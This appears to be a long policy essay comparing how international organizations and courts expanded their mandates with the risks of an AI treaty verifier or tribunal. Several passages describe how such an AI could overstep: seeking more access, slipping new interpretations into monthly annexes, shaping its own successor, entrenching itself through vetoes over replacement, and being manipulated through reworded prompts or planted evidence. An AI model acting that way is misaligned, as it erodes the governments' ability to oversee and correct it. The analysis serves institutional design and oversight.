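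Penalties came only after further votes. The Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare what it had hidden, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the full membership voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, the Oman Observer reported. Reuters (2026) described the suspension as largely symbolic.

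The members could also relax the penalty. The Assad government fell in December 2024, and its successor opened sites and records to inspectors. On 9 July 2026, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, even though 19 of the 26 issues the secretariat had raised were still open (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). The secretariat kept its power to name perpetrators after the crisis that had produced it, and in January 2026 it issued a fifth report, on an attack from 2016 (OPCW, 2026).

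A coalition of states drove the decisive step at the OPCW and used a voting rule to bind others that had refused it. The staff helped prepare the step and argued for it. Meier also warned that findings of guilt could increase the pressure for military strikes, a consequence the decision does not mention.

A secretariat that offends a powerful member can fare much worse. In 2002, the United States forced out the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, fearing that his inspectors' work would weaken its case for war in Iraq. The members removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back.

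### Powers that the treaty leaves out

Under the doctrine of implied powers in international law, organizations can claim some powers that no treaty lists. In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted to claim compensation, but its Charter did not say that it could. The International Court of Justice advised in *Reparation for Injuries* (1949) that it could, because the UN has the powers its duties require, even where the Charter does not state them.

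The judges all agreed that the UN could claim for harm to itself, but split 11 to 4 over whether it could also claim for the harm to the victim. One dissenter, Green Hackworth, argued that an implied power must serve a power that the treaty expressly grants, and that a broad duty is not enough. Suppose the treaty setting the training cap tells the AI to verify compliance and gives it access to computing logs. On the majority's approach, the AI might also question A's engineers if it could not verify compliance otherwise, while on Hackworth's it would have to show that it needed the interviews to use the logs.

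Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, argues that even a generous reading of the convention does not cover the 2018 vote, because verification concerns whether a state has undeclared weapons, while attribution concerns what it did in a particular conflict. He also cites the Court's 1996 ruling on a request from the World Health Organization, which held that a correctly conducted vote cannot give an organization a power it lacks. The supporters' best reply is that the convention bans the use of chemical weapons and lets the conference decide any matter within the treaty's scope.

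The members never put the question to the Court. In practice, the majority that wanted the power also decided that the treaty allowed it.

### How the IMF's conditions spread

Barnett and Finnemore use the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to show how expertise can widen a mandate. Governments founded it in 1944 to oversee fixed exchange rates and lend to countries running short of foreign currency. Its founding articles contained little about what a borrower had to do in return. The United States, the main source of the money, pressed for conditions from the start, and the IMF's executive board had largely accepted them by the early 1950s.

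The staff then supplied a theory of which conditions mattered. In 1957, Jacques Polak, an economist at the IMF, published a model that in its simplest form comes down to one line:

change in foreign reserves = change in money held − change in domestic credit

If people want to hold 50 more in money and the banks create 80 in new credit, the country loses 30 in reserves. This made a shortage of foreign currency a problem of domestic credit, much of which went to governments, so a lender could now justify limits on a borrower's budget as a way to protect the country's reserves.

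The IMF's loan conditions expanded in the 1980s and 1990s to include privatization and trade reform. When a programme failed, its economists could always conclude that the reforms had not gone deep enough. In its January 1998 agreement with the IMF, Indonesia even promised to end a monopoly on cloves. The staff's ideas contributed much to this expansion, but powerful governments also wanted many of the conditions, and the United States had pressed hard for reform in Indonesia. The creditors had chosen to attach conditions to loans, and the economists largely determined how much of a country's economy those conditions covered. The IMF later retreated somewhat, narrowing its guidelines on conditions in 2002. In 2009, it stopped formally tying loan payments to structural reforms.

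### How common is this?

Scholars write about the IAEA and the IMF partly because they grew, so the famous cases make growth look more common than it is. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations founded since 1815 had ceased to exist. Many of these were small or regional, but their mandates did not grow without limit.

Mandates also turn over within organizations that survive. Most of the UN's current mandates date from the past ten years, according to casquebleu's blog post *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, which cites figures from a senior UN official's presentation. The post takes this as a sign that old mandates lapse on their own. That may be too optimistic, since a task can look new when members have only renewed it in a fresh resolution. The post also notes that UN departments defend their mandates to justify their budgets,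 as principal-agent theory would predict.

Staff overstep only under certain conditions. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack* (Heldt and colleagues, 2022) compared 16 UN institutions and found two combinations of conditions that led to slack. Both included staffing rules that favour the secretariat, together with either wide access to third parties or extensive delegated authority and a vague mandate. A vague mandate alone was not one of the paths to slack, which is mildly reassuring for A and B.

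Tighter control may also do less than governments hope. Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *Principal control and the risk of agency slack in international organizations*, measured how closely member states controlled the staff of eight organizations and how inclined the staff were to evade that control. They argue that control limits what staff can do but does not explain how hard they will try to evade it. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, adds that staff seek new work selectively, on issues that the most powerful member cares about, because that member can reward them. Üzümcü's campaign fits this pattern, since the United States shared his goal.

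An international organization's growth can create limits on its power. In *When international organisations grow, power spreads*, Jetschke and Standaert found that regional organizations tend to divide power among more organs as they gain authority, which creates checks and balances. GIGA, a German research institute, warned in 2017 that growing authority also provokes a backlash, which can lead to stagnation or even reversal.

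### Which causes would carry over to an AI?

An AI has no pension or promotion to protect, so it lacks the most familiar motive in principal-agent theory, but the people around it would still have that motive. The company that supplies the model would profit from a larger contract, and officials on a joint commission would gain from having more to supervise. If the company depends on A's government for business, Liu's finding suggests the AI's work would drift towards A's priorities.

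The AI could also tend to seek more access, as a bureaucrat might, even though it has no career to advance. Suppose its developers train it with a penalty of 10 for each breach it misses and 1 for each false alarm. More records would reduce both kinds of error, so the training would favour asking for more records whenever the treaty allowed it. In Jankauskas and colleagues' terms, the AI's inclination to push at its limits would come from its training. A and B could test for that inclination before they signed, which they could hardly do with a future director-general.

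The causes of growth that Barnett and Finnemore identify apply almost completely to an AI. It would have to classify runs, sites and delays, and officials would defer to it because it had read far more than they had. Its mandate might also grow faster. The IAEA took about two decades to move from inspecting facilities to judging whole states, which gave governments time to object. An AI could apply a new interpretation of the rules to every data centre in both countries on the same afternoon.

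Failure can also lead states to widen an inspectorate's mandate. Iraq's secret nuclear programme led them to strengthen the IAEA's, even though its inspectors had been visiting one of the programme's sites without detecting it. If A and B's AI missed a large training run, the two governments might well give it more access.

A contested vote like the one in June 2018 could not happen while A and B were the only members, because either could refuse. It could happen if they admitted other states and let a two-thirds majority decide. The other members might then give the verifier a power that A had never accepted, as happened to Russia.

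For an AI, the equivalent of staffing rules is the choice of who selects, retrains and replaces the model. Heldt and colleagues found favourable staffing rules in both of their paths to slack, so A and B should probably guard this choice closely. The two states should be especially careful about letting the AI help design its successor. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) observes that officials regularly help states design new organizations and gain discretion over the design even when they openly oppose what the states want.

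The two governments, A and B, are most vulnerable to the method that the IAEA's secretariat used in 2002, when it presented a new approach, the Board took note and the work went ahead. The AI could use the annex to a monthly summary to report a change in how it counts training runs, and it might get no reply from either government. A and B could prevent this by agreeing that no new interpretation takes effect until both have signed it, and that silence counts as a refusal.

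## How did international courts turn settling disputes into making law?

Judges can acquire a new power by explaining a decision, whereas a secretariat usually needs a vote, or at least a board that does not object, before it can use one. Governments and companies can then use the judges' reasons to guess how the next case will go and plan around it. Some international courts have built large bodies of law this way, although governments have stopped courts that did so.

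### How a ruling becomes a rule

In *Judicialization and the Construction of Governance* (1999), the political scientist Alec Stone Sweet described the process as a loop. Two parties make an agreement and later disagree about what it means. They take the dispute to a third party, who rules on it and justifies the ruling with a general principle. That principle clarifies or changes the rules for later cases. The parties adjust their conduct and do more business because the rules are clearer. They then have new disputes under the new rules, which they take back to the same third party.

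The third party gives reasons largely to protect itself. Both sides chose it because it seemed neutral, and now it has to rule against one of them. According to Stone Sweet, a judge can make the loss easier to accept by presenting the ruling as an application of existing rules and by looking for an outcome that both sides will tolerate.

Suppose A has again resumed a training run after a six-week break, and the AI must decide how long a break must be for the next session to count as a new run. A wants 14 days and B wants 180. If the AI expects A to defy any ruling above 100 days and B to defy any ruling below 60, it can safely choose anything in between. If it picks 90, A loses the case because its two sessions count as one run, but A can accept the rule. A's companies then start taking 91-day breaks. The next dispute might be about whether a company may train a copy of the model during the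 break, a question that would hardly matter without the first ruling.

Stone Sweet's main international example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that took effect in 1948. Diplomats ran it and kept lawyers out. From the 1950s, small panels made up mostly of diplomats heard disputes, but the accused state could refuse to take part or could stop the panel from reporting. In the 1960s, governments filed only seven complaints. Trade between the four largest trading powers then grew from $44 billion in 1969 to $592 billion in 1989, and governments began to litigate questions their negotiators had failed to settle, such as farm subsidies. Of the 207 complaints they filed up to 1989, 72 percent came after 1969.

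The panels' rulings also grew longer, from an average of 7 pages before 1970 to 48 pages after 1985. Panels increasingly cited earlier rulings, even though the member states refused to recognize those rulings as precedents. By the end of the 1980s, panels claimed the power to answer questions that the complaining state had not raised, and to publish a ruling after the parties had settled. Governments nevertheless complied with 74 percent of the rulings against them in the 1980s. In 1995 they replaced GATT's organization with the World Trade Organization (WTO), where one state can bring another before a panel without the other's consent.

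These figures fit the loop but do not prove that the rulings drove it. Trade was growing anyway, and the United States had wanted stronger dispute settlement since the 1970s. Stone Sweet accepts that compulsory jurisdiction could not have come about unless the most powerful traders wanted it, but he argues that decades of experience with panels helped persuade them.

### Two European rulings

The treaty that created the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, gave its court a fairly modest role. As the political scientist Karen Alter explains in *Who Are the "Masters of the Treaty"?* (1998), governments mainly wanted the European Court of Justice to stop the Community's own institutions from exceeding their powers. Only the Commission, the Community's executive, or another member state could accuse a government of breaking the treaty. Under Article 177, a national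 judge could ask the Court what Community law meant, but the Court could not decide in such cases whether a national law complied. Alter relies partly on interviews with former negotiators and officials held more than thirty years later, but the national ratification debates of 1957 support their account.

In 1960, the Dutch company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany and had to pay a duty of 8 percent, up from 3 percent. Article 12 of the treaty forbade member states to raise duties on each other's goods. But it did not mention importers, and the Dutch government argued that only the Commission or another state could complain. In its *Judgment of 5. 2. 1963 — Case 26/62*, the Court held that the Community was "a new legal order of international law". Community law gave rights to individuals, including some that the treaty did not expressly grant, so the company could rely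 on Article 12 in a Dutch court, under a principle lawyers call direct effect.

In the next case, Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, refused to pay an electricity bill because he objected to Italy's nationalization of the industry. In March 1964, Italy's Constitutional Court held that a later Italian statute overrode the treaty. Four months later, the European Court held in *Costa v ENEL* that Community law takes precedence over national law. It reasoned that a state's promises would mean little if its parliament could cancel them with an ordinary statute. The argument is sensible, but no clause of the treaty established such a rule. The closest was Article 189, which made one kind of Community legislation directly applicable in every member state.

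Together, the rulings turned Article 177 into a way of enforcing the treaty. An importer who thought a national law broke the treaty could sue at home, and the local judge could refer the question to the European Court. The Court would reply that it could only interpret Community law, then describe the kind of national law that would violate that law. In a passage Alter quotes, Federico Mancini, one of the Court's judges, wrote that it led the national judge "hand in hand as far as the door".

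### Why governments put up with it

Scholars agree that the Court went well beyond what most governments had expected, but disagree about why it succeeded. In *Europe before the Court*, Burley and Mattli (1993) emphasize the self-interest of people below the level of government. Companies could save money by challenging national rules, lawyers gained a new field of practice, and national judges gained the power to set statutes aside. Technical legal language also made the Court's work look less political than it was, which helped protect it from attack.

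The legal scholar Joseph Weiler put more weight on the authority of courts themselves. *A Quiet Revolution* (1994) describes the Court as imposing a regime of compliance almost as rigorous as a federal state's. A government can defy an international court fairly easily but finds it much harder to defy its own judges. Weiler had earlier argued that governments tolerated strict enforcement because they kept control of new legislation. From 1966 a member state could in practice veto measures that threatened its important interests, so it had less reason to fear that the Court would hold it to rules it had opposed.

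Alter objects that the authority of law cannot explain the timing, because the Court was already a court when it was weak. Her explanation starts with the different time horizons of judges and politicians. A minister cares about the result of today's case, while a judge may care more about the principle, which will matter for decades. In *Costa*, for example, the Court announced a sweeping principle but the nationalized company stayed in business, so Italy's government had little to defy.

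By the time the principle began to harm governments' interests, national judges were applying it, so governments could no longer tell their officials to ignore the Court and had to persuade judges with legal arguments. Governments also found it hard to change the Court's powers, because every member state had to agree and some usually liked the ruling that another wanted to reverse.

National judges began cooperating with the European Court of Justice for different reasons and at different speeds. *The Evolving Judicial Politics of European Integration* describes how lower courts used referrals to the Court to get round their own superiors. Senior courts had more to lose, and an international court that depends on domestic judges for its power can lose some of it when they resist. Italy's Constitutional Court waited until 1984 to let ordinary judges set aside, on their own authority, statutes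 that conflicted with European law. In May 2020, Germany's constitutional court refused to accept the European Court's approval of a bond-buying programme, calling its reasoning incomprehensible.

Alter's explanation seems the strongest of the three because it accounts for both the slow start and the later growth. But it still depends on the litigants Burley and Mattli describe, because without their lawsuits national judges would have had few questions to refer.

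### The trade court that ran out of judges

The WTO's founders added an appeals court, the Appellate Body, and made its rulings very hard to block. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, members adopt an appeal ruling unless they decide by consensus to reject it. Any member at the meeting can prevent that consensus by formally objecting, as the winner almost certainly would.

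The Appellate Body had seven seats. Its judges served four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them had to hear each case. Appointments followed the ordinary consensus rule, so any government could block a new judge, even though none could block a ruling on its own.

The United States eventually used that power. The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) justified this by arguing that the judges missed their 90-day deadline, gave opinions on questions they didn't need to answer, and told panels to follow earlier appeal rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. Its main complaint is that the judges filled gaps in the agreements, although the dispute rules forbid rulings from adding to or diminishing members' rights and obligations. The report objects to Americans having to obey "a rule imposed by three individuals sitting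 in Geneva".

The dispute over "zeroing" shows why both sides thought they were defending the text. Governments may charge extra duty on dumped goods, which a company exports for less than it charges at home. Suppose a company charges 100 at home and makes two export sales, at 90 and 110. The average export price is 100, so on average there is no dumping. An official who uses zeroing counts the first sale as dumping by 10 and the second as 0 instead of minus 10, so the average margin becomes 5. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the practice. The judges had a reasonable basis, because the anti-dumping agreement requires a "fair comparison" of prices, though it does not mention zeroing. The American reply was also reasonable, because the same agreement requires panels to accept a national authority's interpretation if it is one of several permissible ones.

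Member states could have settled such questions by rewriting the agreements, but they seldom agreed on new rules, so the judges' answers stood. Governments that disliked those answers could realistically overturn them only by attacking the court.

The United States blocked a South Korean judge's reappointment in 2016 and began blocking all appointments the following year. On 10 December 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving the Appellate Body without enough members to hear an appeal. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but the Appellate Body now has no judges. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report until the appeal is over, so the report remains unadopted. Losing governments have thus regained much of the blocking power they had under GATT.

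The block has lasted through changes of president, and Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse it. On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). American officials said they had identified 56 cases between 2000 and 2019 in which the judges had created new rights or obligations. Members missed their own 2024 deadline for repairing the system. A day of talks on wider reform at their conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

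Trade law has survived in a weaker form. Panels still hear cases, and some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. But the episode counts against part of Stone Sweet's account. He wrote that by the end of the 1980s a future without effective dispute settlement was no longer a serious option for GATT's members. His examples of how parties can stop the loop included leaving the agreement and refusing to comply, but not leaving the judges' seats empty.

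### Zimbabwe and the Southern African tribunal

States that are not superpowers can also stop an international court. The Southern African Development Community (SADC) opened a tribunal in Windhoek, Namibia, in 2005. Individuals could sue a member state there if they had exhausted the remedies in domestic courts or if those courts offered none.

In 2007, a white Zimbabwean farmer named Mike Campbell took his government to the Southern African Development Community (SADC) tribunal, and other farmers joined him. Zimbabwe had amended its constitution in 2005 to let the government take farmland and to bar courts from hearing challenges. The tribunal ruled in November 2008 that the amendment denied the farmers access to justice and discriminated against them by race. Zimbabwe argued that SADC's treaty listed human rights only as a principle and contained no standards for judging land reform. The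 judges answered that member states had a duty to respect the principle, much as the European Court had found rights for importers in a promise between governments.

Zimbabwe refused to comply, and its High Court declined to enforce the ruling in 2010. The tribunal reported Zimbabwe's refusal to SADC's heads of government. In August 2010, they ordered a review of the tribunal and did not reappoint or replace the judges whose terms were ending, which effectively suspended it. They extended the suspension in 2011, and in 2012 they decided that any future tribunal would hear only disputes between states.

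South African courts did enforce the ruling. In 2015, a house that Zimbabwe's government owned in Cape Town was sold at auction to pay the farmers' legal costs. South Africa's Constitutional Court held in 2018 that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully by helping to suspend the tribunal, which by then had been inactive for eight years.

### What separates growth from reversal

The histories differ most in who could bring cases, who enforced the rulings and what happened when governments failed to agree on judges.

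| | European Court of Justice | WTO Appellate Body | SADC Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private access | Mostly through national courts | None | Direct |
| Enforcement by domestic courts | Widespread, after early resistance | Very little | Refused in Zimbabwe |
| No agreement on a new judge | The old judge stays | The seat stays empty | The seat stays empty |
| Result | Lasting growth | Growth, then paralysis | Suspension within five years |

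Letting private parties sue gives a court more cases, but it can also make the court more vulnerable. Governments are often reluctant to sue each other over how they treat their own citizens, because they could be sued in turn, but a farmer who has lost his land has no such worry. Individuals therefore bring cases that could destroy a young court, which needs domestic judges to enforce its rulings so that governments cannot easily ignore them. Europe's Court had such judges when its rulings became burdensome for governments, whereas Zimbabwe's courts sided with their government.

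A veto over appointments is dangerous to a court mainly when judges must leave at the end of their terms even if no one has replaced them. European governments also had to agree unanimously on judges, who served six-year terms. But under the Court's statute, judges stay in office until they are replaced, so a government that blocked an appointment would have kept the previous judge in place. The same rule might have saved the Appellate Body. Its judges finished some pending cases after their terms ended, and the American report lists this among their violations.

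Three courts are too few to establish a general rule. Europe's member states were also democracies with fairly independent judges and a strong interest in trading with each other, which may have mattered more than any treaty clause. Still, a case from West Africa supports the idea that defaults matter. In 2009, Gambia asked its regional partners to restrict their common court after it ruled for a detained journalist. The partners declined, and the court kept its powers.

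### An AI tribunal between two nuclear powers

Nuclear rivals might never let the loop start. Stone Sweet suggests that in some of their conflicts, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept a third party. Their arms control treaties support this. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the two governments took complaints to a joint commission of their own officials, with no judge. The United States objected in 1983 to a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. A and B might hope an AI tribunal would be faster, and they might trust it more readily than a foreign judge.

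If states A and B did appoint an AI, A's companies would probably have no right to sue B's government. But they would badly want to know whether a planned training run was legal before spending billions on it. If the treaty let them ask the AI in advance, they would provide a steady flow of questions, as importers did in Europe. The AI could answer a thousand of these in a week, whereas GATT's panels had almost nothing to interpret in the 1960s.

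A and B's courts would be unlikely to enforce the AI's answers. In 2008, the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts without legislation by Congress, and Texas then executed the prisoner in the case. In a country where the government controls the courts, judges would be even less likely to enforce an AI's ruling against it. But insurers and customs officers could enforce the AI's rulings instead. If insurers refused to cover a data centre without the AI's approval, or customs officers held back its chips, companies would obey the AI even if their own courts didn't require it.

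Precedent would also be hard to keep out, as it was under GATT. Even if the treaty limited each of the AI's rulings to the case at hand, a frozen system would decide cases so consistently that companies could learn its rules from past decisions.

The main difference from a human court would be the effect of a veto over appointments, because an AI does not retire. If the system runs until both states agree to replace it, a state that the current AI favours can keep it by refusing every successor. If its authority instead expires every four years unless both states renew it, either state can end it by withholding consent, as the United States did to the Appellate Body by blocking appointments. Expiry is the safer default against an AI that has become a ruler, but it would also let a cheating state wait for the term to run out. The states could reduce that risk by letting the old system finish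 cases begun before the expiry date but not take new ones.

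## How much power lies in interpreting unclear treaty terms?

In October 1985, the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty banned the development and testing of missile defences in space, and defined a missile defence as a system "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The administration's lawyers argued that this definition excluded defences based on other physical principles, such as lasers, so the United States could develop and test them in space. Critics in the Senate replied that the word "currently" showed the list was only an illustration. The administration said it would keep to the stricter reading for the time being, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. For eight years, the legality of a programme that cost billions of dollars a year had depended largely on one word, and no third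 party had the right to interpret it. A and B's AI would have the right to interpret every word of the training cap, unless the treaty withheld that right.

### Why negotiators leave terms vague

Much of the vagueness in treaties is accidental. Negotiators cannot foresee every case, and *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that they may also lack time or staff, or agree only on superficial points. It suggests that treaties written for AI agents could be far longer and more detailed, because software can search very long texts quickly, but acknowledges that longer texts can create new ambiguities.

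Governments also leave terms vague so that both sides can sign. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel took this to mean some of the territories, while Arab governments took it to mean all of them. The French text, "des territoires occupés", more naturally means all of them. A resolution that settled the point would probably not have passed.

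A and B could have the same trouble with the word "train". Suppose A's companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed, while B's companies use it less. A definition that counted all reinforcement learning as training would restrict A more than B, so the negotiators leave the word undefined. When the AI later has to interpret it, the AI must decide a question on which the two governments had already failed to agree.

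### What the Vienna Convention tells an interpreter to weigh

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules of interpretation in Articles 31 to 33. The United States never ratified it, but the State Department regards it as a statement of customary law, which applies to all states.

Under Article 31, an interpreter reads the treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any side agreements from the time of signing. The interpreter must also consider later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, later practice that shows they agree on a meaning, and other international law that applies between them. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one.

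Article 32 lets the interpreter use the negotiating record to confirm a reading, or to choose one if Article 31 leaves the meaning obscure or produces an absurd result. Under Article 33, versions of a treaty in different languages normally have equal authority. If their meanings still differ after the interpreter has applied the other rules, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles them.

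Later practice can come close to rewriting a treaty. The UN Charter requires important Security Council decisions to have "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this wording means that any of the five could block a decision by abstaining. But the Council had long adopted decisions despite such abstentions, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted that practice.

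Article 31 does not set how much weight each of these factors should get, so two honest interpreters can follow it carefully and reach opposite results.

### One model, two rulings

Suppose the treaty says that neither state will "train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations". State A trains a model on text with 0.6 × 10^26 operations, then runs reinforcement learning with another 0.5 × 10^26. Of that 0.5 × 10^26, 0.4 × 10^26 goes into generating the model's attempts at problems and 0.1 × 10^26 into adjusting the model afterwards.

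On a broad reading, training includes everything A did to produce the finished model. The total is then 1.1 × 10^26, which is 10% over the cap, and the AI must return "not compliant". On a narrow reading, generating an attempt counts as running the model, as a customer would, which the treaty does not limit. The total is then 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 × 10^26, and the AI must return "compliant".

The Vienna rules might not settle it. The following evidence is invented, but none of it is far-fetched.

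| What the interpreter weighs | Evidence | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Engineers call the whole second stage training | Broad |
| Context | An annex exempts "running a model" from the cap | Narrow |
| Object and purpose | The preamble's aim is to limit the most capable models, and reinforcement learning makes models more capable | Broad |
| Later practice | For two years both states have left attempts out of their reports, and neither has objected | Narrow |
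| Negotiating record | B proposed counting attempts, A refused, and the delegates moved on | Unclear |

A competent lawyer could write a convincing opinion for either side. The choice matters far beyond A's one model, because companies would plan around it. Let P be the operations a company spends on the first stage, R those it spends on reinforcement learning, and u the share of R that adjusts the model. The narrow reading turns the cap into this rule:

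P + u × R ≤ 10^26

In A's case u is 0.2. Under the ruling, a company that uses 0.5 × 10^26 operations on the first stage could then use 2.5 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning and still comply. Its total of 3 × 10^26 would be three times what the broad reading allows. If the AI chose the broad reading instead, A's companies might have a separate model write solutions and train the new model on those. The AI would then have to decide whether the separate model's operations count too.

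The first ruling would be hard to undo even if the treaty gave it no authority over later cases. If A and B both follow the narrow reading for a few years, their conduct becomes later practice under Article 31, and any future interpreter, including a replacement AI or a human tribunal, has to weigh it. In 2018, the UN's International Law Commission concluded that a state's silence may count as acceptance of a practice when the circumstances call for a reaction. It added that silence about a reading by a treaty's expert body should not be presumed to be acceptance. It is unclear whether an AI would qualify as an expert body, so A and B would be wise to write the same rule for the AI's readings into the treaty.

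### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A and B could avoid appointing a common interpreter. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each state design its own AI agents to obey its instructions loyally but refuse any action that would breach a named treaty. The main danger it identifies is agents that are loyal but lawless, which it calls henchmen. They might break a treaty to help their government without being ordered to, and other states could not tell whether the government had given an order. Agents that refuse to breach the treaty would make A's promise to comply more believable, with fewer foreign inspectors inside its buildings.

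In one version of the design, an agent ordered to start the reinforcement learning first checks the goal and the planned steps for treaty problems. It finds the clause that the plan might breach and reasons through the plausible readings. If the text is not clear enough, it may consult other international law or the rulings of a body attached to the treaty, and then rank the readings. Finally, it estimates how likely the plan is to breach the treaty. If this legal risk is above an acceptable level, it refuses and may suggest another plan.

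The level of acceptable risk could matter as much as the interpretation. An agent might think there was a 60 percent chance that the broad reading of a treaty was right and that its planned action was therefore forbidden. It would go ahead if the risk limit were 70 percent and refuse if it were 50 percent. Whoever set the limit would decide many unclear cases in advance.

The proposal offers two ways for agents to interpret a treaty. One is to apply the ordinary Vienna rules, which do not specify who may interpret a treaty. An agent's reading would guide its own behaviour but bind no one else. But a neutral judge looks for the best reading, while a government's lawyer looks for a defensible one that suits the government. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that states would want their agents to lean somewhat towards the lawyer's approach, and suggests that the parties might overlook minor differences.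 In the training example the difference would not be minor, because A's agents could approve a project three times as large as any that B's agents would allow.

Incomplete or false evidence could also mislead the agents. Negotiating records are often scattered or closed to outsiders, and a state could plant false evidence of how governments apply the treaty. The proposal cites 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 percent of the time.

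States could instead write their own rules of interpretation, which the Vienna Convention permits. A and B could define "training" in detail. They could also tell their agents to treat the conduct of other treaty-following agents as the main evidence of later practice, which would help the agents converge and make them harder to deceive. This second idea is risky because, if machine conduct became the main evidence of what A and B had agreed, the agents could gradually change the treaty by applying it. The proposal imagines each agent making tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year, far more evidence than governments produce of their own views.

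*Treaty-Following AI* proposes limiting that danger with a tribunal or arbitral body whose human members would have the final say. This would give A and B the common interpreter they lacked at the start. The body would rule on both real incidents and hypothetical cases, so that agents had guidance before trouble arose. The paper acknowledges that such a body could drift from what the states intended and drive them to withdraw, and it cites the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body as a warning.

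It also admits several technical weaknesses. An agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, and training can make models favour what their users want to hear. An agent might argue that the treaty binds only states and therefore not the agent itself. A group of agents could also break the treaty without any of them noticing if one ran the first stage with 0.6 × 10^26 operations, another ran the second with 0.5 × 10^26, and each found its own work legal. B would also need a way to check that A had not secretly replaced its agents with obedient ones.

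### Tests of AI as a judge

A series of experiments has compared AI models with human interpreters. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a test that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The task was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had behaved the same way, but the judges had responded to sympathy.

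A and B might like a judge that sympathy cannot sway, but one that follows precedent so faithfully would also make the first ruling on reinforcement learning harder to reverse. The experiment used only one case, so it is weak evidence about treaties. Posner thinks AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture he gave in April 2026.

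Research on interpreting contracts and statutes points to a more basic problem, which is that a model's answer can change when the question is reworded. In 2024, the law professors David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel tested whether models answered questions about contracts consistently, using five scenarios and 20 paraphrases of each question. Jonathan Choi repeated the exercise in 2025 with 2,000 paraphrases for each scenario. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), he found the models unreliable when the wording changed, in ways that differed from model to model. In that paper's own tests, which were in English, small changes in a prompt could also change the answer, and even the models that matched people best were weak predictors of how native speakers would read a text.

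This weakens one of the main attractions of a frozen AI, that it would treat identical evidence identically, because two governments would never describe their evidence in identical words. Suppose the AI returned "not compliant" for 70 percent of the ways of describing A's project. If A had a copy for testing, it could privately try descriptions until it found one of the other 30 percent. The two states want copies to build trust in the system, but they could also use them to learn how to manipulate it. A and B could reduce this risk by having the AI answer hundreds of neutral paraphrases of each question and report how the answers split.

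A further difficulty, according to *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), is that models can produce persuasive legal rhetoric without doing the legal reasoning behind it. *Treaty-Following AI* describes how people anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup moot court, a student competition in international law. The briefs earned average to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect, though the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organization. The paper also reports experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked models about customary international law. The models could describe the correct method, which is to look at what states do and what they believe the law requires. But further questioning revealed that they had instead searched the general literature and used sources such as reports by non-profits.

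GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the leading models of December 2026 are far more capable, so their answers may well be steadier. That would help A and B only up to a point. In the training case, even a better reasoner couldn't find the agreed meaning, because the governments never agreed on one. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, that private interests inherently shape language models. B would make the same objection to any model from one of A's companies.

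### An AI arbitrator already at work

The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. At first it handled only construction disputes between two parties who were willing to argue entirely on documents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reported that AAA-ICDR had trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and described it as the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution had used to generate awards. According to National Law Review, it was initially limited to claims of up to $25,000.

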